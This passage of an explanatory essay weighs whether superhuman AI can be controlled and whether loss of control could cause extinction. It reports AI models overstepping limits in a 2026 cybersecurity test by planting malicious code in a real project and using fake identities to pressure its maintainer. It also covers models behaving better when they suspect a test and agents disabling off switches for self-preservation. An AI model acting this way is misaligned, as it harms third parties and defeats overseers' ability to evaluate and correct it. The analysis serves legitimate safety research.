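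Lasting control also depends on the people who are supposed to exercise it. Russell notes that a machine might gradually change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. People could then approve of everything it did without being meaningfully in charge. He also worries that people will keep choosing AI that is slightly more helpful than is good for them, because learning and effort are tiring. A working off switch would be of little use to people who no longer knew how to run a power station without the machine.

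## Whether control is possible, and how far it has come by late 2026

No existing method meets these requirements, and some computer scientists argue that none ever will. If their mathematics is right, no amount of money or ingenuity can make control possible. Other researchers are more hopeful because some recent AI models behave much better in tests than earlier ones did.

### The halting-problem argument

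The best-known proof is in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2021. The proof builds on the halting problem, the problem of finding a single procedure that can take any program and any input and report correctly, in a finite time, whether the program will stop. For example, a program that counts down from ten soon stops, while one that searches for an odd number divisible by two runs for ever.

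Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applied it to its own code and then did the opposite of what it predicted. The program would stop if the procedure predicted that it would run for ever, and otherwise run for ever, so the prediction would be wrong in both cases.

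Alfonseca and colleagues start from a best case, in which programmers can write down perfectly reliable rules for preventing harm. They call a superintelligent machine containable if some control procedure stops it from acting whenever it would harm people, and otherwise lets it act. This requires a test for harm, and they prove that no general test exists:

1. Suppose that a procedure called Harm can take any program and any input and report correctly whether running the program would harm people.
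2. Choose any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone. If *T* stops, HaltHarm then does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm therefore harms people if *T* stops, and harms nobody if *T* runs for ever.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer "harmful" means that *T* stops, and "harmless" means that it doesn't.
5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem. Since nothing can do that, Harm cannot exist.

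For example, *T* could search for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it found one. To determine whether HaltHarm was safe, Harm would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, the eighteenth-century claim that no such number exists.

This proof concerns all possible programs, but a superintelligent machine runs one particular program. To apply the proof to such a machine, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can simulate any program, that the state of the world it responds to can include any program, and that it can do at least one harmful thing. They conclude that containing the machine is also impossible.

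That conclusion doesn't quite follow. They quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine, one that can imitate any other. Suppose someone asks a mathematician to work through a program by hand and to shoot her colleague if it ever stops. We can predict that she will refuse without solving the halting problem. She can carry out any calculation, and she could fire a gun, but she wouldn't let the result of a calculation decide whether she fires. A machine might be predictable in the same way.

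Their definition of containment is also very strict, because it requires the control procedure to allow everything harmless. The theorem does not rule out a more cautious procedure that blocks every program it cannot prove safe. Such a procedure would never let a harmful program through, but it would sometimes block a harmless one. If it could prove almost nothing safe, it would hardly ever let the machine act, and the machine would be of little use.

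### Programs that people design to be checked

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", simple idealised computers that write as many symbols as possible before stopping, given a fixed number of internal states. No general procedure can identify them. In 2016 mathematicians were not sure which five-state machine was the busy beaver, because about forty others had neither stopped nor been proved to run for ever. Although the general problem remains undecidable, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every five-state machine in 2024 with a computer-checked proof.

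Likewise, a proof that no procedure can check whether every program is safe leaves open whether people can write programs whose safety they can check. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. This follows from Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. But they argue that people can build provably aligned AI systems from a finite set of operations, each of which has been proved to be aligned. Alignment would then come from the system's design rather than being added afterwards. They would also require every system to halt after finitely many steps, so that the question of whether it halts would not arise.

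This is a good reply to the theorem, but it is far from a method. Some properties survive when programmers combine operations. If no operation can delete a file, no program made from those operations can delete one either. Harmlessness does not always survive. It may be harmless to tell a stranger that a family is on holiday, or where they keep their spare key, but telling him both could be harmful. Melo and colleagues also treat the definition of human values as a separate problem, and proving that a machine satisfies the wrong definition would not show that it is safe.

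Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They acknowledge that engineers mathematically prove that some safety-critical programs, such as those for train scheduling, do what they should. But they argue that this method, called formal verification, works only for very restricted programs and inputs, whereas a machine that helped with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a fully general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. They may well be right, but this is a judgement about engineering that their theorem does not establish. Developers train today's leading models on enormous amounts of data rather than assembling them from operations proved safe, so Melo and colleagues' approach would require a very different kind of system.

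### Yampolskiy's wider case

Yampolskiy focuses on the hardest version of the control problem, controlling a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, because a solution to that would also handle easier cases. He grants that some systems are fully controllable, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses.

One of Yampolskiy's arguments is that control and safety conflict. He imagines a passenger in a self-driving car who says, "Please stop the car!" Under what he calls explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that she needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes her to the gym, because it has decided that she would benefit from the exercise. Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement offers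 both control and safety, because people who keep control can give foolish or malicious orders, and handing over the decisions means giving up control.

The example shows that literal obedience is dangerous, but control doesn't have to mean literal obedience. A passenger who can cancel the trip to the gym can still correct the machine, which is the power that matters here. She might use that power badly, just as she might drive badly, and that is a reason for a few safeguards. It doesn't show that reasonable control is incompatible with reasonable safety.

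Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, summarises another of Yampolskiy's arguments, which uses the order "Disobey this order". Obeying it means disobeying it, and vice versa, so no machine can follow every order. This is true, but it is equally true of people. Haider argues only that complete control is impossible, and she defines complete control as being able to predict everything an AI does and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. People rarely need that much control. The owner of a chess program can't predict its moves, since otherwise she could play as well as it does, but she can be fairly sure that it won't take the money in her bank account.

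Haider's argument from Löb's theorem raises a more serious difficulty. Suppose an AI takes only actions that it can prove will turn out well. Before building a more capable successor, it has to prove that the successor's own proofs can be trusted. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness, let alone that of a stronger system. So an AI that improved itself many times could not simply pass a proof of safety from each version to the next. This is discouraging for anyone who hoped to settle the matter with one proof about the first version, but less so for people who would accept strong evidence. Haider herself recommends managing the risk with monitoring and human oversight, and accepting a small rate of error, rather than pursuing perfect containment.

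Yampolskiy's most general argument is that nobody has proved the control problem solvable. He says computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and that safety researchers have skipped this step. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't support his conclusion that the problem has no solution. The lack of a proof supports only the weaker claim he makes in the same paper, that people "currently don't know the status of the AI control problem" with any confidence. In 1900 nobody had proved that powered flight was possible, but engineers went on to build working aircraft without such a proof.

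The lack of a proof that AI can be controlled would count against controllability if people would probably have found one by now. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes, thinks that early failures are weak evidence. He says that researchers usually solve a clean algorithmic problem, or prove it impossible, within about ten years, and that a messier problem may break down into a long list of fairly easy tasks. When Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, calls safe AI impossible, he means "I can't see any way to do that", not that someone has mathematically proved it impossible from stated assumptions. He added that with 200 years and no penalty for failure, he would feel relaxed about humanity's chances of solving the problem.

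The optimists whom Yampolskiy quotes have no proof either. Tobias Baumann, for example, argues that people can design an AI's goals and structure however they like, and that only one approach has to work. He put the chance of aligning AI with its operators' goals at about 90 per cent, or about 80 per cent after allowing for the views of people who disagreed with him. Even the higher figure only matches the *q* of 0.9 in the worked example, which left a 1 per cent risk of extinction.

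### What a proof of impossibility would change

Suppose someone did prove that people would lose control of any superhuman AI they built. Premise 2 of the argument would then be permanently true, and nobody could take the second way out. In the worked example, *q* would fall from 0.9 to 0, and the observer's risk would rise from 1 per cent to

(1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0) × 0.2 = 0.1,

or 10 per cent. To bring it down to one in a million through the first way out alone, the observer would have to be 99.9995 per cent sure that nobody would ever build superhuman AI. Since there is no good argument that it is technically impossible, this confidence would have to come from a belief that people would choose not to build it.

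Christiano notes that discovering that alignment is impossible could help people agree not to build dangerous systems, because nobody wants an unaligned one. This is plausible, but agreement would still be hard. Investors lose interest in a perpetual motion machine once they understand that it can't work, but an uncontrollable AI might work extremely well and earn its owners a great deal of money until it turned against them. Some developers would also persuade themselves that a proof of impossibility did not apply to their design.

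The existing proofs fall far short of this. They show at most that nobody can guarantee control in every case, so *q* can't be exactly 1. Nobody can guarantee that an airliner will land safely either, but people fly because failures are rare. How often control fails is an empirical question, and by late 2026 researchers had begun to collect evidence on it.

### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading AI models before and after release. In July 2026 it gave seven models a hard cybersecurity exercise, in which they had to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of 122 runs, a model went beyond the exercise and took action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions AISI counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

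In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five.

AISI's set-up made the behaviour more likely. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the model to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. But the model behaved this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, though AISI had not explicitly forbidden it either, because it was unclear whether models with alignment training needed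 to be told not to deceive.

Such behaviour appears to be rare in Anthropic's own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's scan of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its testing and training. The scan found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and no others as serious. All four occurred in cybersecurity tests where the model had been told it had no internet access but had been connected by mistake. Four in 481 million is not a failure rate, because in most of the transcripts without signs of internet access, the model probably had no chance to harm anyone outside. The first stage of the scan flagged only 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent, as showing such signs.

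### Knowing better and doing it anyway

AISI then investigated why Mythos 5 had done this. The model had described the people it was attacking as "personas", so it may have mistaken them for part of the exercise. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the incident in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

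After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three runs out of 25. That is a large improvement but still a high failure rate for an explicit order, although operators would normally give such an instruction more directly than in a summary.

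Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing the maintainer was simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who used an assistant would have had the same file. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid reason, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the target was not real. They interpret this as a form of motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency to complete the task.

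Six of the seven models in this part of the study, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. This is a problem for the hope that AI will become safe once it understands what people want. The robot in Russell's off-switch game doesn't know whether an act is good for the human, whereas Mythos 5 could often give the right answer when asked and still did the wrong thing.

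### Is behaviour improving?

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see whether each would try to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model held back, the researchers recorded the main reason it gave.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical barriers |
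| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical barriers |

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic's own assessment also found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested.

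By contrast, the rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0 to 7 to 32 per cent. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported that Astra did this more often than its predecessors. GPT-5.5's perfect score is only partly reassuring, because the model held back mainly when an attack seemed too difficult. A more capable model with the same inclinations would find attacks easier, and Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the rise.

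Other encouraging evidence comes from *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory and found no confirmed cases.

### Models that suspect a test

Järviniemi and colleagues describe two ways in which a model's suspicions can distort the results. In one, a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated attacks because it believes nobody will get hurt, so the test makes it look more dangerous than it is. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. Its attack rate of 32 per cent may therefore overstate how often it would attack on the real internet, although the attacks broke the rules of the exercise either way.

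A model that thinks someone is testing its alignment may behave unusually well, which would make it look safer than it is. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, while the later Anthropic models did so much more often. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 said 45 per cent of the time that it was at least partly an alignment test, again much less often than the later models.

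The effect could be large. A model might never attack when it suspects a test, but attack 20 per cent of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 95 per cent of test runs, the testers will see attacks in only 1 per cent. If it never suspects one in ordinary use, it will attack in 20 per cent of similar situations there, which is 20 times the rate they measured. This example is hypothetical, but when Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July incident, they found that models which suspected an alignment test generally did not attack. A low rate of bad behaviour in tests therefore doesn't rule out a much higher rate elsewhere.

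According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of better training or greater awareness. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to alignment. Both explanations could be partly true, since training that makes a model more careful may also make it quicker to question its situation.

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. Souly and colleagues found that the models they tested could not reliably tell their scenarios from real use, which makes the absence of sabotage more convincing. But realistic tests will be harder to build as models improve. A model's suspicion that it is being tested also does not protect people in ordinary use. In the July incident, a model treated real people as part of a simulation.

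### Does success carry over to superhuman AI?

On a hopeful reading of this evidence, control is an engineering problem and engineers are making progress on it. The attack rate fell from 60 per cent with Mythos 5 to 0.3 per cent with Mythos 5.1. Aviation and medicine also became safer through many small corrections, without first needing a theoretical proof of safety. The later Anthropic models also show that greater capability doesn't always bring worse behaviour.

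Progress has not been steady, though. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes Anthropic as calling the final version of Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, "greatly improved", while acknowledging that some reckless and deceptive behaviour remained. Mythos 5 then produced the worst results in AISI's study. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties people rely on to oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

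Even a perfect score would not give a sceptic nearly enough confidence. If a model's true rate of attack were 1 per cent, testers would still have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no attacks in 300 runs. In the worked example, someone relying on control alone could accept only a one in 100,000 chance that it would fail. To show with 95 per cent confidence that even the failure rate per run was that low, testers would need about 300,000 runs without a failure. The runs would also have to resemble the situations that matter, and the model would have to behave the same way in testing as it does elsewhere. An AI that ran a company or an army would face far more than one such situation, so the chance of at least one failure would be higher than the rate per run.

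The comparison is a little unfair to the developers, because AISI chose its scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, and most failures would not be catastrophic. A model that attacks in 0.3 per cent of these scenarios may do so much less often in ordinary work. Engineers also rarely rely on a single safeguard. In July 2026, human review worked when the model's training failed, and AISI's staff stopped the test within an hour of discovering the problem.

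Those other safeguards are the most likely to weaken as AI becomes more capable. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The maintainer could see that something was wrong with the code, but a superhuman programmer could presumably write malicious code that looked fine to every human expert, and invent much more convincing colleagues. People survive today's failures and can learn from them, but they might not survive a failure by a superhuman system.

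None of this shows that control will fail. If developers keep learning from failures while the systems are still weak enough to contain, they may have working control methods by the time they build superhuman AI. But the 2026 tests measured systems that people could still catch and switch off, so they provide little direct evidence about systems beyond that kind of control.

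## Does losing control lead to extinction?

Premise 3, which Russell leaves unstated, is that uncontrolled superhuman AI could cause human extinction. Popular estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, are little help in judging it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people who quote a figure mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control itself. So Yampolskiy's 99.99 per cent can't be used directly as a value for *r*, the chance that everyone dies if control fails.

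An AI that nobody could stop would kill everyone only if it had a reason to do something fatal and the means to carry it out.

### Where the motive is supposed to come from

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If it is right, a superhuman AI might have proving theorems as its only goal and give no weight to human survival. This is not very alarming by itself, since such an AI might leave people alone.

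The instrumental convergence thesis, also Bostrom's, holds that some intermediate aims help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The usual list includes staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, improving one's abilities and acquiring resources. In an example from Bales and colleagues, the theorem-proving machine could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers. A machine whose only goal is to do nothing would be an exception.

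The two theses are meant to work together. The machine needs electricity, land and computers, which people also want, and it has a reason to stop anyone who might switch it off. Nothing in its goal gives it a reason to protect people. If it is also far more capable than they are, it will probably win any conflict with them. Russell imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, and without hostility towards anyone, it has given every living person tumours because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

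### Does intelligence bring drives with it?

Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun reject the first step of this scenario, arguing that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, and that machines will lack it unless somebody builds it in. LeCun considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios. Russell replies, as he does about the off switch, that a robot sent to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off, whether or not it has a survival instinct.

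Suppose the robot values the coffee at 100 points and nothing else, and there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Leaving the switch alone is worth 99 points on average and disabling it is worth 100, so the robot disables it. If the robot also counted interfering with people as a loss of 2 points, it would leave the switch alone. But if people were determined to stop it and had a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, disabling the switch would gain it 50 points, and the 2-point penalty would no longer be enough to deter it. Russell is right that self-preservation can arise without anyone programming it, but whether it leads to trouble depends on what else the machine values and how much it stands to gain.

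The philosopher Maarten Boudry developed a more detailed version of the evolutionary objection with Simon Friederich. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* distinguishes the persistent drives of evolved creatures, which are tied to self-preservation, from the narrow, temporary targets that people give machines. Natural selection produced those drives because it favours whatever survives and copies itself. AI systems instead undergo something like domestication, in which developers keep the useful and docile ones and discard the rest, as breeders did with dogs. Boudry accepts that self-replicating AI in the wild could evolve an instinct for self-preservation after millions of rounds of selection, and he supports a ban on releasing such AI.

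Domestication is a reason for some optimism, but breeders select for what they can see. Boudry concedes that developers, too, may increasingly select behaviour they like without fully understanding what produces it. A system that behaved well only when watched would pass that kind of selection. A machine can also do harm without an evolved drive. In the July 2026 incident, Mythos 5 attacked strangers' software apparently just to finish an exercise. Boudry regards deception by language models as mere appearance because the model has no stake in the outcome, but malicious code does the same damage whether or not the model has one.

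This argument also doesn't address premise 3, because domestication describes AI that people control and premise 3 concerns AI that they don't. Boudry and Friederich therefore give a better reason to expect people to keep control than to expect them to survive losing it. Once copies were running where nobody could delete them, the ones best at avoiding deletion would last. Boudry points out that parasites almost never kill off their host populations, but a parasite needs its host, and a sufficiently capable AI might eventually manage without people.

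### Two notions of intelligence

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022) argue that the case for AI extinction risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. As Bales and colleagues explain the objection, orthogonality may be true if intelligence means skill at finding the means to a given end, which is how Bostrom uses the word. But Müller and Cannon think a machine could threaten humanity only if it had a richer, general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its goals and change them. Such a machine would look for rational and ethical coherence, so it might not keep an arbitrary goal. If they are right, orthogonality does not hold for the machines that could threaten humanity.

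Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such self-examination. If general intelligence and dangerous goals often occur together in people, it is hard to see why they couldn't in machines. Reflection also doesn't guarantee a change of mind. Someone can think carefully about the arguments for vegetarianism, find no answer to them, and keep eating meat.

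The narrower kind of intelligence may be dangerous enough anyway. A system could find the best plan for seizing a country's power stations without judging whether they were worth seizing. Superhuman planning, persuasion and research could all require the ability to question one's own goals, but nobody has shown that they do, and Müller and Cannon would have to show it to block the argument.

Still, orthogonality only concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Bales and colleagues discuss AI researcher Ben Goertzel's point that safety depends on the goals future systems will actually have. Training data, technical limits and developers' intentions will narrow the range of goals. This may make systems safer, since developers usually want them to be helpful. But somebody might deliberately build a machine that seeks power, and that danger would not depend on instrumental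 convergence.

### How much power would it want?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three increasingly strong claims made in discussions of convergence. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents will probably pursue power. The third, which the extinction argument needs, is that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. To illustrate why the first claim does not imply the others, Thorstad notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

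An AI therefore has to be badly misaligned before convergence becomes catastrophic. Thorstad notes that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly a threat. He also doubts that advanced systems would misunderstand instructions as crudely as Russell's cancer-curing machine. He asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, and it refused for the right moral reasons. The refusal is weaker evidence than it looks, because Mythos 5 could often explain why an attack was wrong and carried on with it anyway.

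Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that power-seeking is the normal case. Thorstad examines a well-known result by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). In one of their examples, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. Each room contains several states that the agent can move between, while shutdown is a single state it can never leave. If we shuffle the agent's rewards among all the states in every possible way, entering a room is the better choice more often than shutting down, because the rooms have more states that might contain something the agent values. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

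In reply, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most shuffles of the agent's values favour going there. If real agents would go, engineers have an easy way to make them safe. But a sophisticated agent might see that counting sheep is not very different from being switched off. The number of states would then be a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the original argument relied on counting them. The objection is persuasive, because an agent acts on the values it has, and the result of shuffling them depends on how someone chose to divide the possible outcomes into states.

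In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what an AI would choose if its desires were random, and finds that it would still favour some kinds of choice over others. It would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its current desires. The second bias supports Bostrom, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals.

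The results on power are mixed. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a choice among three. If Sia's desires are random, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be her favourite, so she takes the second door three-quarters of the time. But plans that keep options open are also less predictable, which makes her less likely to choose them. In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision. Bales and colleagues add that nobody will draw an AI's desires at random from all possible desires, so we may not learn much about real systems from this result or Turner's.

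Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the convergence thesis has some truth but may not predict much. Often we can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. For example, a shipping company is more useful than a television network for moving steel, but less useful for changing people's minds. Owning both is still better than owning either, so Tarsney finds the thesis more predictive for agents that have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

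That exception matters here because a superhuman AI that had defeated every attempt to control it would be close to absolute power. Convergence is therefore most plausible in the case that premise 3 describes. Even so, an AI could want complete power in order to protect people, like the benevolent machine that refused to hand back the power stations.

### Conflict without destruction

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue in their work on survival stories that AI systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc makes the simpler objection that the same is true of nation-states. States pursue long-term aims, favour some people over others and come into serious conflict, but nobody concludes from this alone that a very powerful state would destroy humanity. To make that case, one would have to describe a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the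 psychology of the people in charge of them.

Svarc makes a similar point about convergence. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always want more. To support a prediction of destruction, Svarc says, convergence would have to be the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI's best chance of getting everything it wants is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity. Future systems might have many goals at once, including a wish to defer to people or avoid violence.

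Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to this, but they see a difference between states and superhuman AI. States keep the peace partly because each fears the damage the other could do. This deterrence requires the two sides to be roughly comparable in power, and people might have no way to threaten a vastly more capable machine. They also point out that they are considering thousands of years, and that states could cause extinction over such a period too.

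The objection about deterrence is right, and it seriously weakens the analogy. But large countries also put up with small neighbours for reasons such as trade, law, moral scruples and lack of interest. Without deterrence, human survival would depend on whether the AI had reasons of this kind. People have protected some weaker species at great expense and wiped out others without meaning to.

Cappelen and colleagues suggest that AI systems would have more to gain from resisting if people treated them badly. People might constantly replace them with better models, take the products of their labour and frustrate most of their goals. The paper divides the risk into three probabilities: that the AI seeks power and self-preservation, that people treat it very badly, and that a catastrophe follows if both happen. If these are 50, 20 and 30 per cent, the overall risk is 3 per cent, which fits the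 paper's claim that convergence takes a few percentage points off the chance of successful alignment.

An AI might fight people because they could switch it off, but once they could no longer do that, it would not need to kill them for its own safety. This motive therefore better explains why an AI might take power than why it would kill the last survivors. Competition for resources is more worrying, because defeated people would still need farmland, water and a tolerable climate.

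### Could an AI kill everyone?

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, leaving aside why it might try. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered to wipe out. The team examined three dangers and counted only the death of the whole species as extinction, not the collapse of society.

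| Danger | What RAND concluded |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not extinction, even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads |
| Engineered disease | Plausible with a combination of pathogens, but the AI would also have to reach isolated communities |
| Changes to the climate | Ordinary warming would not be enough, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would |

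The nuclear result is the most surprising. The explosions could not reach everyone, there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The greenhouse gases are more frightening because survivors could not escape them by hiding. Industry can already make them, they last for hundreds or thousands of years, and the amount required weighs less than the plastic the world produces each year.

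Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it adopted extinction as an objective, gained control of the relevant physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and kept going without human support after society began to collapse. Vermeer adds that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

A superhuman AI outside human control would probably be good at persuasion and concealment, and given time it could probably gain access to factories and laboratories. That would meet part of RAND's list. The remaining conditions are that the AI aims to cause extinction and can survive without people. The first is a difficulty for the convergence argument, which predicts that an AI will seek resources, not that it will try to kill everyone. A resource-seeking AI would have little reason to search remote islands for a few thousand survivors.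 But if it needed neither breathable air nor food, it might change the atmosphere or the oceans for its own purposes. RAND's list leaves out the possibility that everyone could die this way without the AI ever having adopted their deaths as a goal.

An AI in 2026 would struggle to carry out any of these plans. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that RAND considered it impossible "at present" for AI to cause nuclear weapons to be used, because the command systems have strict safeguards. RAND warned that this could change if governments gave AI a part in launch decisions or if AI gained unauthorised access. In RAND's disease scenario, people oversaw and carried out the attack. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports on a Lancet study that describes the danger as unlikely and also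 emphasises malicious use, which requires no loss of control.

RAND's work gives a sceptic some support, since it suggests that killing everyone is much harder than killing most people. But it doesn't justify an *r* of one in 50,000, the figure a sceptic needed in the worked example to dismiss the risk by this route alone. The team looked for reasons to think extinction impossible but found two ways it might happen. They also studied known dangers, and a superhuman AI might discover others. Nobody can say how much weight to give to undiscovered weapons, which is a reason not to be very confident about *r* in either direction.

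### Checkpoints along the way

An AI with a motive and a method would still need time, and people might use that time to stop it. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made this argument in 2023 in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They denied that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants altered the atmosphere and probably helped to kill off three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. One species destroys another by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by changing the environment. They argued that AI was doing none of these things.

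AI also depends on people for its electricity, chips and cables. Richards and colleagues therefore expect a superintelligence to protect people, much as people have reason to protect the plants that produce their oxygen. Before a superintelligence could do without people, someone would have to automate mining, shipping, power generation and chip-making, and each step would give people a chance to reconsider. They see giving AI autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction as another point at which people could reconsider. They consider extinction possible but too unlikely to be a global priority.

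Their point about dependence agrees with RAND's, and an AI that still needs people is much less likely to attack suddenly. But dependence only gives the AI a reason to delay an attack until it no longer needs people. It also protects only the people the AI needs, who might be a few million engineers and miners out of eight billion people.

Swoboda and colleagues lay out the argument's premises, which are that a dangerous superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints and that people can intervene at each one. The argument concludes that people can prevent the catastrophe. The checkpoints include the decision to build the machine at all, where Pinker's advice is "don't build one". Later ones include giving up control of the resources it runs on, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons, and failing to shut it down.

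Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could stop the machine once it exists. It could earn money on financial markets, impersonate people, break into military networks and hide copies of itself, so it might never need anyone's permission. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn off the computers. By 2023 he too was warning of an existential risk, though mainly from misuse. Swoboda and colleagues see a better chance of intervening before the machine is built, but people would have to recognise the danger in time and cooperate. They note that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023.

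This reply may overestimate what an AI could do. Being able to break into a bank doesn't mean it could run a copper mine, and no amount of intelligence can build a chip factory overnight. Richards and colleagues are right that the physical world would slow an AI down. The larger problem with their argument is that a chance to intervene helps only if people take it.

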